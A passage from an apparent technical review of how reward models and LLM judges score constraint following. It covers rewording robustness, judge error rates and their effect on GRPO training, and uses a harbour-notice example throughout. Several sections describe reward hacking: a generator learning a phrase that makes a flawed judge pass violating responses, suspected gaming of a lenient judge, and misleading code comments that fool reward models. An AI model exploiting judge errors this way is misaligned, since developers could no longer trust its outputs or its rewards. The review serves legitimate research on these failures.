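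RewardAnything's 81.9% is weak evidence about this risk, because Yu and colleagues' example principles are broad qualities, such as an encouraging tone or language free of jargon. Its scoring instructions also reserve the top score for responses that combine perfect adherence with excellent quality. A lively 81-word notice could therefore outscore a dull 79-word one. That would be reasonable if length were only a preference, but an 80-word limit should rule out the longer notice.

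The table sets out what one would expect for different constraints on the harbour notice:

| Constraint | What makes it difficult | Expected help from separate text | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write for people who have never owned a boat | The criterion is unusual, but checking it takes ordinary understanding | Large | Gains of 8 to 13 points in every RABench category |
| Don't give a reason for the closure | Annotators usually prefer informative notices | Large | The hard pairs in RM-Bench |
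| At most 80 words | The model must count | Small if the request already states the limit | Filtered principles on the IFEval pairs |
| Make at least a third of the sentences questions | The model must count twice and compare the counts | Small | No direct test |

The second row covers constraints that ask for something that would normally make a response worse, on which reward models in GENIES failed badly. RM-Bench's hard pairs create a milder version of this conflict, because the correct response is brief and plain while the incorrect one is detailed and well formatted. Qwen3-8B chose correctly in 74.4% of these pairs when Yu and colleagues gave it a principle that put accuracy above length and style, and in 63.5% when Anugraha and colleagues gave it their generic rubric. On the easy pairs, where presentation favours the correct answer, the model did slightly worse with the principle,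 at 76.4% against 80.1%. A model that followed the principle would show this pattern, since it would stop relying on presentation even where presentation was a good guide. The two groups used different prompts and output formats, so the principle may not account for the whole difference. RewardAnything, which was trained to follow principles, reached 84.4% on the hard pairs and 89.4% on the easy ones.

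Judges on IF-RewardBench did best on numerical and format constraints, which complicates the third row and seems to contradict the idea that exact limits are the hard case. But the best of those judges were large reasoning models from late 2025, while GPT-4o and Gemma-2-27B date from 2024. Poor counting is a weakness of particular models, not of supplying the constraint as text. A reward model with 8 billion parameters is small enough to score every response during training, but may still miscount. For a model that counts reliably, "at most 80 words" could be easier to judge than "a wry tone", because people who understand the request can still disagree about whether a notice is wry.

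## Do scores survive a change of wording?

"At most 80 words" and "keep it to 80 words or fewer" set the same limit, so any response that meets one also meets the other. Researchers can therefore reuse their existing labels to test whether a reward model's scores change when a constraint is reworded.

Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, turn this idea into a condition on rankings. Let x be a request and y_w and y_l the better and worse responses, and let x′, y_w′ and y_l′ be versions with the same meaning. A robust reward model r should satisfy:

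r(x, y_w) > r(x, y_l) exactly when r(x′, y_w′) > r(x′, y_l′)

The condition concerns rankings because some harmless changes, such as adding quotation marks, could justify a slightly lower score for both responses. Suppose a reward model gives these scores to notice A, which has 33 words, and notice D, which has 95:

| Constraint in the request | Score for A | Score for D | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
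| "At most 80 words" | 4.1 | 3.6 | A |
| "Keep it to 80 words or fewer" | 3.7 | 3.9 | D |

The ranking has flipped, so the reward model fails the test. If both scores had fallen by 0.4, the ranking would have stayed the same and the model would have passed. GRPO training would also have been unaffected, because GRPO subtracts the group mean from each score.

### What reWordBench found

Wu and colleagues applied 28 transformations to response pairs from RewardBench, an older benchmark on which the best reward models scored at least 95%. Some transformations use fixed templates, such as adding spaces around punctuation. Others imitate everyday variation, including paraphrases and typing errors, and the rest target code, mathematics or safety. They tested seven scalar reward models and three generative ones. The table shows accuracy before and after five of the transformations for three of the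 scalar models. Accuracy before transformation varies because each transformation applies to different parts of RewardBench.

| Transformation | Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | InternLM2-20B-Reward | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spaces around punctuation | 85% → 82% | 89% → 89% | 92% → 91% |
| Typing errors | 83% → 66% | 88% → 82% | 91% → 87% |
| Paraphrase | 83% → 68% | 88% → 80% | 91% → 75% |
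| Swapped answer formats in mathematics | 91% → 71% | 94% → 95% | 95% → 73% |
| Misleading comments in code | 80% → 39% | 96% → 56% | 93% → 22% |

In RewardBench's mathematics problems, every correct answer appears in a box and every wrong one under a heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, both Skywork models lost roughly 20 points, so they had probably relied partly on the format to identify correct answers.

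Misleading comments put the most models below chance. Wu and colleagues added "# bad" after each line of the correct program and "# good" after each line of the wrong one, and eight of the ten models then chose correctly less than half the time. This change is closer to a trick than to a rewording, since it adds false claims about each program's quality without changing what the program does.

The paraphrase row is the most relevant to constraints, but Llama-3-70B-Instruct paraphrased both the request and the responses, so the drop could come from either change. It could also come from paraphrases that altered the meaning, since Wu and colleagues checked only a few by hand.

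### Training paraphrases to score alike

Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores. Their training data contains responses y with human scores s, and they added a paraphrase ỹ of each response. The loss for each example is:

loss = (r(x, y) − s)² + α(r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))²

The first term pulls the score towards the human score. The second penalises any gap between the scores of the response and its paraphrase, with a weight α of 10. The table compares this "regularised" model with one trained on the first term alone.

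| RewardBench category | Training | Original accuracy | Accuracy after transformation | Drop on paraphrases | Drop on other transformations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Standard | 93.6% | 78.3% | 5.0 | 15.9 |
| Chat | Regularised | 90.5% | 82.6% | 1.4 | 8.3 |
| Chat Hard | Standard | 70.6% | 54.1% | 6.6 | 17.1 |
| Chat Hard | Regularised | 66.4% | 57.7% | 6.4 | 8.9 |
| Safety | Standard | 84.6% | 75.3% | 11.8 | 9.1 |
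| Safety | Regularised | 78.9% | 73.1% | 3.9 | 5.8 |
| Reasoning | Standard | 86.6% | 65.9% | 4.9 | 21.9 |
| Reasoning | Regularised | 84.9% | 69.1% | 5.5 | 16.6 |

Surprisingly, training on paraphrases made the model more robust in every category to transformations it had never encountered (last column). Oddly, it hardly helped with paraphrases themselves on Chat Hard and Reasoning.

The smaller drops overstate the benefit of regularisation, because the regularised model was also less accurate before transformation. On Chat Hard, the overall drop roughly halved, from 16.6 points to 8.7, but slightly more than half of that reduction came from the lower starting accuracy. Accuracy after transformation rose by only 3.6 points. On Safety, the regularised model was less accurate both before and after transformation.

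Regularisation led to somewhat better outputs. Wu and colleagues used each reward model to choose the best of 64 responses, and fine-tuned a generator on responses chosen this way. Llama-3-70B-Instruct, acting as judge, preferred the regularised model's outputs in up to 59% of cases. Among responses of nearly equal length, the figure ranged from 52% to 58%, on samples small enough that the lower end could be due to chance. The judge assessed general quality, so these results don't show whether the outputs followed constraints better.

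This remedy could do harm for some constraints. Notice B paraphrases notice A but replaces "harbour office" with "port office", which breaks the keyword constraint. A reward model that correctly scores A at 4.1 and B at 3.6 would incur a penalty of 10 × 0.5², or 2.5, for the difference. A paraphrase that lengthens a notice from 79 words to 82 creates the same problem. Developers could avoid it for hard constraints by running a code checker on each paraphrase and discarding those that change the verdict.

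Another option is to paraphrase the request instead of the response. Wu and colleagues tried this in preliminary experiments and report that it worked less well, but they give no figures. Their training data consisted of open-ended conversations, so the result is weak evidence about requests that depend on an exact constraint.

### Teaching the model what should matter

An alternative is to train the reward model on differences that should change the score as well as ones that shouldn't. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduces a version of this approach called Crome. A language model first lists the attributes that determine an answer's quality, such as accuracy and relevance, then rewrites answers to make them better or worse on one attribute at a time. Each rewrite is paired with the original answer, and the reward model learns to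 prefer the better one through the usual Bradley-Terry loss.

Crome also takes pairs of answers and attaches them to an unrelated question. Neither answer is now relevant, so the correct label is a tie. If Δ is the gap between their scores, the loss for a tie is:

loss = −½[log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

The penalty is lowest, at 0.69, when the two scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2. If notices A and D appeared under a request for a soup recipe, a reward model that still preferred A for being shorter would get a higher penalty than one that scored them equally. The method builds something like the deletion control into training, but it changes the whole task. Keeping the harbour request and removing only the word limit would teach the model more directly that the limit matters.

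Srivastava and colleagues reconstructed reWordBench, which was not publicly available, and used it to test reward models built on Gemma-2-9B. In the pairwise format, where the model reads both responses together, average accuracy was 60.0% with standard training, 64.7% with RRM, an earlier augmentation method, and 72.7% with Crome. Crome beat RRM on 21 of the 23 transformations in this format. When the model scored each response separately, average accuracy was 61.5% with standard training, 65.7% with RRM and 69.8% with Crome.

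Much of this gain reflects a better reward model overall. When responses were scored separately, Crome gained 8.3 points over standard training on the transformed pairs, but it also gained 6.3 points on the original RewardBench. About two points of the improvement therefore came from losing less accuracy under transformation. In the pairwise format, about six of the nearly 13 points gained came from this.

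Srivastava and colleagues also tried labelling an answer and its paraphrase as a tie, which is close to Wu and colleagues' approach. This worked better than using no ties, but not as well as other kinds of tie. They warn that a paraphrase may accidentally change an attribute that matters, as happens between notices A and B.

### Rewording the question put to a judge

Nobody seems to have published a test of whether a trained reward model's scores change when only the constraint is reworded. The closest evidence comes from studies of prompted LLM judges in which researchers reworded the evaluation question and kept the judged text fixed.

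*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert et al., 2026) tested five models on the same judging tasks, with the instructions phrased five ways. Consistency was measured with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa averaged 0.40 across phrasings, compared with 0.89 when the models received an identical prompt five times and 0.80 for people working from the reworded instructions. The models were more consistent about whether an answer was correct (0.47) or supported by evidence (0.69) than about the general quality of open-ended responses (0.28). Some of the inconsistency may be reasonable. In one pair of prompts, the criterion is "understandable" in one and "clear and easy to comprehend" in the other, and a response could meet the first but not the second.

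A judge may also change its verdict when the same prompt is repeated. To account for this, *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) has each judge assess every item four times, twice under each of two phrasings. Suppose a judge gives the same verdict on 97% of items when the prompt is repeated and on 90% when it is reworded. Rewording then accounts for seven of the ten percentage points of disagreement. Across 25 judges, rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, and the effect was large enough to matter in practice on two. The effect was largest when judges rated a summary's coherence from 1 to 5, roughly three times the next largest. Verdicts were more stable when judges chose between two responses, which is mildly encouraging for reward models used only to rank.

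Settling how to interpret a rubric before judging begins can make scores less sensitive to its wording. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) does this by converting the written rubric into a fixed scoring specification. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, its scores stayed relatively stable when the rubric was paraphrased or reordered, while scores from methods that relied directly on the rubric's text tended to shift more.

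A stable score is only useful if it depends on the criterion. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) kept 1,000 medical conversations and responses fixed and reversed the meaning of the criterion, so every verdict should have flipped. Only 16.8% flipped for Gemma's responses and 32.2% for LLaMA's. Mistral-7B, a small model, wrote the reversals, so some may have been faulty, but probably not enough to explain such low rates. A judge this insensitive to the criterion could do very well on a rewording test, and so could the reward models in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, whose scores changed relatively little even without the question.

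### Rewording constraints for generators

Tests of generators do isolate the constraint's wording. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) changed only how the prompt stated the constraint, keeping the task, target and code checker the same. The table gives the share of responses that complied, averaged over eleven models for the exact word count and six for the others.

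| Constraint | Direct wording | "Do not" wording | "Avoid" wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| An exact number of words | 49.5% | 39.0% | 28.9% |
| A keyword exactly once | 77.4% | 55.3% | 44.3% |
| Between 8 and 12 words | 89.4% | 85.8% | 80.6% |
| JSON with a set list of fields | 13.1% | 16.1% | 20.6% |

The direct wording was "Answer using exactly eight words", and the "avoid" wording was "Avoid using any number of words other than eight". Negative phrasing wasn't the only cause of the drop in compliance. In a separate comparison of nine models, moving the number to the end of a positive sentence lowered compliance from 54.9% to 36.7%. For JSON, a structured data format, the "avoid" wording did best.

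People had little trouble with these phrasings. All five annotators agreed that "Your answer should have no length other than N words" required exactly N words, yet models' compliance was 12.2 points lower than with the direct wording. The wording "Use no word count except N" also changed the order of 24.1% of model pairs and moved Claude Opus 4.8 from first place to fifth.

The keyword failures suggest that models sometimes misread the constraint. In the "avoid" version, the share of responses that left out the keyword rose from 22.8% to 58.9%, while repeated use remained rare. A reward model built on a language model with the same weakness might prefer harbour notices that omit the word "harbour".

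More natural rewording seems to do less damage. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a language model rephrase the IFEval prompts and tested 46 generators. GPT-5 met every constraint in 95.9% of the original prompts, and in 90.4% of cases it succeeded on both the original and all three rephrasings. If its failures had been independent, the second figure would have been 0.959⁴, or about 85%, so its failures under different phrasings overlapped more than chance would predict. Even so, more than half of the prompts that GPT-5 failed under at least one phrasing were ones it had passed in their original wording. The small model Qwen3-0.6B fell from 58.0% to 41.4%. For most models, rephrasing did less harm than adding a constraint or changing the existing one. But Dong and colleagues reworded the whole prompt, so their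 results don't isolate the effect of the constraint's wording either.

### The missing test for reward models

A test for reward models could borrow most of this design. RewardBench 2 already has response pairs with code-checked labels and a single added constraint. Researchers could reword that constraint, leave everything else identical, and reuse the labels. To catch models that ignore the constraint, they would also need versions in which the ranking should change:

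| Length constraint | Correct choice | Choice of a model that always prefers shorter text |
|---|---|---|
| "At most 80 words" | A | A |
| "Keep it to 80 words or fewer" | A | A |
| "Avoid going over 80 words" | A | A |
| "Don't go under 80 words" | D | A |

The shortcut is visible only in the last row. A pair should therefore count as correct only if the reward model ranks it correctly under every wording, including those that reverse the answer.

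Soft constraints would be harder to test this way. "Formal" and "professional" are close in meaning, but a notice could satisfy one and not the other, and no code checker could confirm that the original label still holds. People would have to judge the responses again under each wording, which would remove the main advantage of a rewording test.

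## Does better discrimination make a better generator?

During training, a generator gets a reward for each response but no information about its judge's accuracy. The judge therefore helps only if responses that satisfy the constraints earn more, on average, than responses that violate them. A short calculation relates that difference to the judge's errors.

### The reward gap

Suppose a judge gives a reward of 1 to every response it passes and 0 to the rest. It passes a satisfying response with probability t and a violating one with probability f. These are also the two expected rewards, so:

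expected reward gap = t − f

Violation recall, the share of violations caught, is therefore 1 − f. *Precision over Diversity* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026; not the group behind LLMBar) measured it for several judges on soft constraints. Each judge assessed a request's constraints all at once, then one at a time. The table shows the resulting gaps if t is 0.95.

| Judge | Recall, all at once | Gap | Recall, one at a time | Gap |
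|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 12.3% | 0.07 | 39.3% | 0.34 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 20.9% | 0.16 | 54.7% | 0.50 |
| QwQ-32B | 33.1% | 0.28 | 57.5% | 0.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.8% | 0.59 | 74.5% | 0.70 |

Judging constraints one at a time triples Qwen-3-32B's gap. The 0.95 is an assumption, and higher recall would be less useful if the judge got it by rejecting more good responses. The published precision figures suggest that it didn't. If t was 0.95 when Qwen-3-32B judged all the constraints at once, t was about 0.94 when it judged them one at a time, provided that both figures come from the same responses. The test used only 100 requests with soft constraints, so the recall figures are probably based on a few dozen violating responses.

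Gupta and Joshi (2026) note in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of faulty rewards, that GRPO subtracts the group mean, which removes f, the part both kinds of response receive, and leaves t − f. Dividing by the standard deviation then removes any effect of scale. An error-free judge that gave 0.16 to satisfying responses and 0 to violating ones would have the same expected gap as Qwen-3-32B judging everything at once. After the division, this error-free judge would train the generator exactly as well as one that gave 1 and 0.

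Errors don't cancel in this way, because they make the rewards vary without widening the gap. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive the result for GRPO:

expected advantage gap = (t − f) / σ, where σ = √(q(1 − q))

Here q is the share of responses that the judge passes. If half of the responses satisfy the constraint, the advantage gap is 2.0 for an error-free judge. For Qwen-3-32B, the gap is 1.1 when it judges one constraint at a time and 0.5 when it judges all of them at once.

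Their theory predicts that training improves the generator whenever t − f is positive, and that random errors only slow the improvement. They tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter model on Python problems for 1,410 steps while flipping some of the rewards at random. The model solved about 12.8% of the problems before training and 20.8% after training with exact rewards. After training with flipped rewards, it solved 18.6% when t − f was 0.7, 13.4% when it was 0, and 0.2% when it was −0.1.

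The kind of error also mattered. With a gap of 0.3, the model reached 16.0% when the checker's only mistake was rejecting correct programs, and 14.6% when its only mistake was passing wrong ones. The formula may explain this difference. When most responses are wrong, σ is much larger if the checker passes 70% of the wrong ones than if it rejects 70% of the correct ones, so the advantage gap is smaller. Constraint judges have low violation recall, so they mostly make the more harmful mistake of passing responses that violate the constraint.

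In practice, random errors can do more than slow training down. Gupta and Joshi describe a Llama model that collapsed when 30% of its rewards were flipped, although t − f should still have been 0.4. Many training runs also penalise the generator for drifting from its starting point. Rad and colleagues show that, with such a penalty, final performance also depends on t − f, so extra training can't fully make up for a poor judge.

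The formula also assumes that the judge's errors are independent of anything the generator can change. Suppose a judge passes any notice that ends "This notice meets all requirements". If one violating notice in a hundred has that ending, this flaw barely raises f. But training rewards the ending, and once every violating notice has it, f is 1 and the gap is zero or negative. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) reports controlled experiments in which the initial error rate did not predict the outcome when the generator could learn to trigger the errors. A gap of 0.50 measured before training may therefore shrink during training.

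### VerIF

Peng and colleagues tested several ways of checking constraints and then used them to train generators, so the checking and training results can be compared. Their method, VerIF, uses code for hard constraints and QwQ-32B for soft ones. On Peng's IFBench, it picked the better response in 58.1% of pairs, compared with 48.6% for code alone, 37.4% for QwQ-32B alone, and 28.6% for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a larger judge that doesn't write out long reasoning.

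They also checked that their generators had room to improve. The generators' success rates on IFEval rose by more than 20 percentage points when they were given 64 attempts at each prompt instead of one. The generators could therefore already write many compliant responses, and training only needed to make those responses more likely.

The training data, VerInstruct, has about 22,000 requests with an average of 6.2 constraints each. To save time, QwQ-32B gave one verdict on all of a response's soft constraints. The table shows results for TULU 3 SFT, an open model trained with supervised fine-tuning but no reinforcement learning. CFBench, unlike IFEval and Multi-IF, includes soft constraints. Pair accuracy is measured on Peng's IFBench.

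| Source of the reward | Pair accuracy | IFEval | Multi-IF, third turn | CFBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 68.4 | 40.3 | 63 |
| Code for hard, QwQ-32B for soft (VerIF) | 58.1 | 84.5 | 54.0 | 72 |
| QwQ-32B for everything | 37.4 | 81.7 | 51.2 | 70 |
| Code for hard, nothing for soft | 48.6 | 74.7 | 46.0 | 59 |
| QwQ-32B for soft, nothing for hard | – | 76.2 | 52.0 | 73 |
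| Code for hard, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct for soft | – | 76.9 | 48.5 | 71 |

The best method on pairs also trained the best generator on IFEval and Multi-IF. Code came second on pairs, 11 points ahead of QwQ-32B in third, but the generator trained with QwQ-32B did better on all three benchmarks, by 11 points on CFBench. In the pair test, code was also used to check soft constraints, but it got few of them right. The rankings probably differ because the test and the training data contain different mixes of constraints. The averages suggest that hard constraints decide most of the pairs in Peng's IFBench, whereas 77.7% of the constraints in VerInstruct, the training data, are soft. A judge's average accuracy can therefore be a poor guide to how well it will train a generator if the test has a different mix from the training data.

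With code alone, the CFBench score fell from 63 to 59, below where it started. The requests still contained soft constraints, but the generator received no reward for following them, so it may have learned to neglect them. Rewarding only the soft constraints gave the highest CFBench score, although the one-point lead over VerIF could easily be due to chance.

Replacing QwQ-32B with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct lowered the IFEval score by 7.6 points and the Multi-IF score by 5.5. Peng and colleagues suggest that judging all the soft constraints in one pass requires step-by-step reasoning. Zeng and colleagues' recall figures support this, since QwQ-32B caught almost three times as many soft violations in one pass as Qwen-2.5-32B, a smaller version of the 72B model. Most of the drop appeared on benchmarks of hard constraints, even though code checked those constraints in both cases. The IFEval scores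 in the table are probably somewhat too high, because Peng and colleagues used IFEval to decide which version of each generator to keep.

QwQ-32B took about 180 seconds to score a batch on eight GPUs, roughly 80% of the time for each training step. Peng and colleagues therefore trained a smaller judge, IF-Verifier-7B, to imitate it. They collected about 130,000 pairs of requests and responses, with responses from six models, and had QwQ-32B write a step-by-step assessment of each pair. They then fine-tuned DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on these assessments. IF-Verifier-7B runs on one GPU and takes 120 seconds per batch.

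| Judge for soft constraints | IFEval | Multi-IF, third turn | SysBench | FollowBench | CFBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 84.5 | 54.0 | 54.7 | 68.6 | 72 |
| IF-Verifier-7B | 80.0 | 52.7 | 49.5 | 68.8 | 70 |
| The same 7B model before fine-tuning | 77.1 | 49.0 | 42.7 | 62.0 | 72 |

Peng and colleagues call IF-Verifier-7B competitive with QwQ-32B. That is fair for FollowBench and Multi-IF but generous for SysBench, which tests whether models obey system prompts, because IF-Verifier-7B trails there by five points. Training with IF-Verifier-7B improved results on every benchmark except CFBench. The paper doesn't report how accurately IF-Verifier-7B detects violations, so the experiment can't show whether better discrimination caused the improvement.

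### "Precision over Diversity"

Zeng and colleagues trained generators on the same dataset and reached the opposite conclusion about soft constraints. They argue that reward precision matters more than constraint variety, and that training on hard constraints alone "consistently" beats training on a mixture of hard and soft ones. Qwen-3-32B judged the soft constraints. The table gives averages over five benchmarks, followed by the scores on CFBench.

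| Generator | Before training | Hard only | Soft only | Mixed | CFBench, hard only | CFBench, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 51.6 | 57.9 | 55.2 | 57.3 | 49 | 51 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 62.0 | 64.7 | 62.4 | 65.0 | 60 | 60 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.6 | 62.4 | 61.5 | 62.0 | 57 | 57 |
| Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | 40.7 | 46.5 | 44.1 | 46.7 | 22 | 25 |

Hard-only training beat soft-only training on average for all four generators, but it did not consistently beat mixed training. Mixed training had the higher average for two generators and never scored lower than hard-only training on CFBench. Across the 20 combinations of generator and benchmark, hard-only training scored higher in 11, mixed training scored higher in 7, and they tied in 2. Their averages differ by 0.6 points or less, and the choice of benchmarks gives hard-only training an advantage because three of the five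 contain only hard constraints.

The results still support a more modest claim, that hard-only training did about as well as mixed training with far fewer resources. It also helped somewhat with soft constraints, raising Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's CFBench score from 44 to 49. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to a general instruction-following skill. Their evidence is that the hard-only generator's attention shifted from the constraints to the main request during training, while the soft-only generator's shifted the other way. This is a weak argument, because the change in attention may not have caused the better scores.

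They also found that the soft-only generator earned about 4% more reward in training than the hard-only one but scored about 2% lower on tests, and took this as a sign that it was gaming the judge. It may have been, but the difference is weak evidence of gaming because a judge that misses 79% of soft violations would give high rewards anyway.

In the most informative experiment, Zeng and colleagues injected errors into the hard-only reward by setting it to 1 with probability p, whatever the response. If the code checker is otherwise exact, this leaves t at 1 and raises f to p, so the gap is 1 − p. Performance did not fall for p up to 10%, and rose slightly on IFEval, but it declined at higher values of p. This result fits the formula, under which a gap of 0.9 is nearly as good as a gap of 1.

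Zeng and colleagues then estimated an equivalent p for the LLM judge from its recall. At p = 50%, the hard-only, soft-only and mixed generators scored within half a point of each other on IFEval, which supports the view that precision explains most of the difference there. They contradict themselves on CFBench, reporting that the hard-only generator did significantly better than the other two under noise but concluding that it failed to generalise. The injected errors were random, so the experiment doesn't cover errors that a generator can learn to cause.

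Increasing the number of constraints in each request, which was meant to test variety, produced no steady improvement. This is a poor test of variety because a request can have six constraints that are all of familiar types. Experiments with exact rewards have found that variety does help.

Zeng and colleagues proposed cleaning the training data in two steps. They first train briefly on the full dataset and drop every request for which no response earns a reward. They then limit each remaining request to one soft constraint, which makes the judge's task easier. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 57.3 when trained on the original data, 62.7 after the first step and 64.8 after both.

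They credit the first step with making the reward more precise, but there is a simpler explanation. Their reward is all-or-nothing, so the generator learns nothing from a request if every response fails at least one constraint. Dropping such requests leaves more useful ones in each batch without making the judge more accurate. The second step, which added about two points, is better evidence for precision. Their best generator therefore still learned partly from soft constraints. They also claim a 58% reduction in training time, but that figure compares the time per step with that of mixed training and excludes the preliminary training run.

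### Why the two studies seem to disagree

In both studies, adding soft rewards to hard ones did at least as well on CFBench as using hard rewards alone, but the size of the benefit differed. For TULU 3 SFT, VerIF's combined reward beat the hard-only reward by 13 points, while the largest difference in *Precision over Diversity* was 3 points. Several differences between the experiments could explain the gap.

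| | VerIF | *Precision over Diversity* |
|---|---|---|
| Judge for soft constraints | QwQ-32B | Qwen-3-32B |
| Reward gap, all at once, if t = 0.95 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Combined reward | Average of one mark for hard and one for soft | 1 only if every constraint passes |
| Main generator | TULU 3 SFT | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
| Hard-only training | Full dataset, soft constraints unrewarded | A hard-only subset |
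| Effect of hard-only training on CFBench | 63 → 59 | 44 → 49 |

The judge is the most obvious difference. If it passes nearly every response on the soft constraints, the code checker accounts for almost all of the variation in the combined reward, and mixed training becomes hard-only training with added noise. Zeng and colleagues found something close to this. QwQ-32B's gap was nearly twice as large, so its verdicts provided more training signal. The comparison assumes that Qwen-3-32B judged all the constraints at once during training, which the paper implies but doesn't state.

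The hard-only conditions also differ. Peng and colleagues kept soft constraints in the requests but stopped rewarding them. Zeng and colleagues describe their hard-only set as 22.3% of the instances in VerInstruct, but in the original paper 22.3% is the share of constraints that concern length or keywords. Each request has about six constraints, so far fewer than 22.3% of requests are likely to contain only hard ones. Zeng and colleagues may have removed the soft constraints from the text or selected requests in some other way. If their hard-only requests contained no soft constraints, the generator could not have learned to ignore them, which would explain why its CFBench score rose while TULU 3 SFT's fell.

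The generators also started at different levels. Peng and colleagues tested both on CFBench before this training, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 74 while TULU 3 SFT scored 63. Qwen's starting score was already higher than TULU 3 SFT's score after training with VerIF, so there may have been less for soft-constraint rewards to improve.

The CFBench scores can't be compared directly across the two studies. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 74 in one and 44 in the other, so the researchers must have used different judges, subsets or scoring rules. The simplest test of whether a better judge produces a better generator would be to swap the judges and keep everything else the same, but no published experiment seems to have done this. The closest is the comparison within VerIF, where a weaker judge produced a weaker generator. Wen and colleagues' results with IF-CRITIC and Skywork-Reward-V2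 suggest the same relationship.

### Accuracy and reward variance

Pairwise accuracy depends only on which response gets the higher score. Suppose one reward model scores notices A and B at 4.1 and 3.6, and another scores them at 4.10 and 4.09. Both rank the pair correctly, but the second barely separates them. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies how this separation affects training. It measures separation by the reward variance, V, the variance of the reward over responses the generator is likely to write.

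They proved that the training time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to V^(−1/3). If the generator writes A and B equally often and nothing else, V is 0.0625 for the first reward model and 0.000025 for the second. The second value is 2,500 times smaller, so the minimum training time is about 14 times longer. A second theorem, for a simplified generator, shows that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow, while training with an almost completely inaccurate one can be fast. The inaccurate model works because it scores one good response much higher than everything else, even though it ranks the rest wrongly.

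Under GRPO, dividing by the standard deviation would make the two reward models above equivalent, because it scales gaps of 0.01 and 0.5 to the same size. But it can't help when every response in a group gets the same reward, which wastes the computation spent on that group and often happens with lenient judges that give only 0 or 1. Suppose the generator writes eight responses to each request, and each has a 50% chance of satisfying the constraint. With an error-free judge, fewer than 1% of groups would have identical rewards. With Qwen-3-32B's assumed error rates, the share would be about 6% if it judged one constraint at a time and 33% if it judged them all at once.

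Razin and colleagues also ran experiments with Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, using an algorithm called RLOO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. They treated a strong existing reward model as the true reward and trained five reward models to imitate it, varying the share of training pairs that came from the generator. They made a sixth by moving the true scores closer together while keeping their order. The table shows some of these reward models and the true reward, all normalised to the same scale.

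| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the generator's own responses | Accuracy on other responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs from the generator | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half from the generator | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| None from the generator | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True scores, squeezed together | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True scores | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed reward model raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate ones did. For the first couple of passes through the data, one of the imitations worked better than the true reward. Across the reward models, variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the improvement in true reward after one pass. The correlation was −0.28 for accuracy on the generator's own responses and −0.51 for accuracy on other responses. These negative values come from only a handful of models, one built to be accurate and slow, so they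 don't show that accuracy is harmful in general. An average of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation, at 0.94.

Accuracy also became more important as training continued. With the imitations, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell, because the generator had begun to exploit their mistakes. High variance can make this worse, since it speeds up learning of whatever is rewarded. In a further experiment with public reward models, training with the highest-variance model raised that model's score the most, but the model was inaccurate and the true reward didn't rise with it.

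A third theorem shows that the best reward model can differ from one generator to another, and the experiments with public reward models supported this. The same can happen with constraints. If a port authority's generator always writes formally, even a perfect judge of formality gives every notice the same reward. The judge would be useful only for a generator that sometimes wrote informally.

An earlier paper, *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), went further and suggested that a reward model could be too accurate. Chen and colleagues trained small T5 language models to answer factual questions, using reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness whose training had been stopped at different points. Moderately accurate reward models produced the best generators. The paper suggests that the most accurate ones encouraged overfitting.

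The evidence for a general rule is thin because it comes from one dataset, and the reward models that scored the final generators were only 70% to 78% accurate. They could mark a generator down for a real improvement. Reward variance may explain part of the result, since the reward models that led to the best relevance and completeness gave more varied scores than the most accurate ones. For factuality, though, the reward model that led to the best results gave less varied scores.

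Best-of-N sampling is different because a perfectly accurate reward model always picks the best candidate, however small the differences between its scores. IF-RewardBench's close match with best-of-eight results is therefore weaker evidence about reinforcement learning. Gupta and Joshi found that accuracy on a fixed test predicts training results only roughly. In one mathematics study they reviewed, judges with accuracies of 81% or less made the generator worse, and those with 92% or more improved it. In another, a far more accurate verifier raised the trained generator's score by only 0.8 points.

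## How does a generator exploit a learned constraint reward?

A fixed test measures a judge's errors on responses collected in advance. Training makes the generator more likely to write whatever earned a high reward, including responses that break a constraint but that the judge passed by mistake. An error too rare to affect a test score can therefore become common during training.

### Selecting for mistakes

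Suppose a generator writes 1,000 harbour notices, 100 of them satisfy a constraint, and the judge passes 90 of those. The table shows how many of the 900 violating notices the judge also passes at different false-pass rates (the share of violating notices it accepts).

| False-pass rate | Satisfying notices passed | Violating notices passed | Accepted notices that are genuine | Accuracy on a balanced test |
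|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90 | 18 | 5 in 6 | 94% |
| 20% | 90 | 180 | 1 in 3 | 85% |
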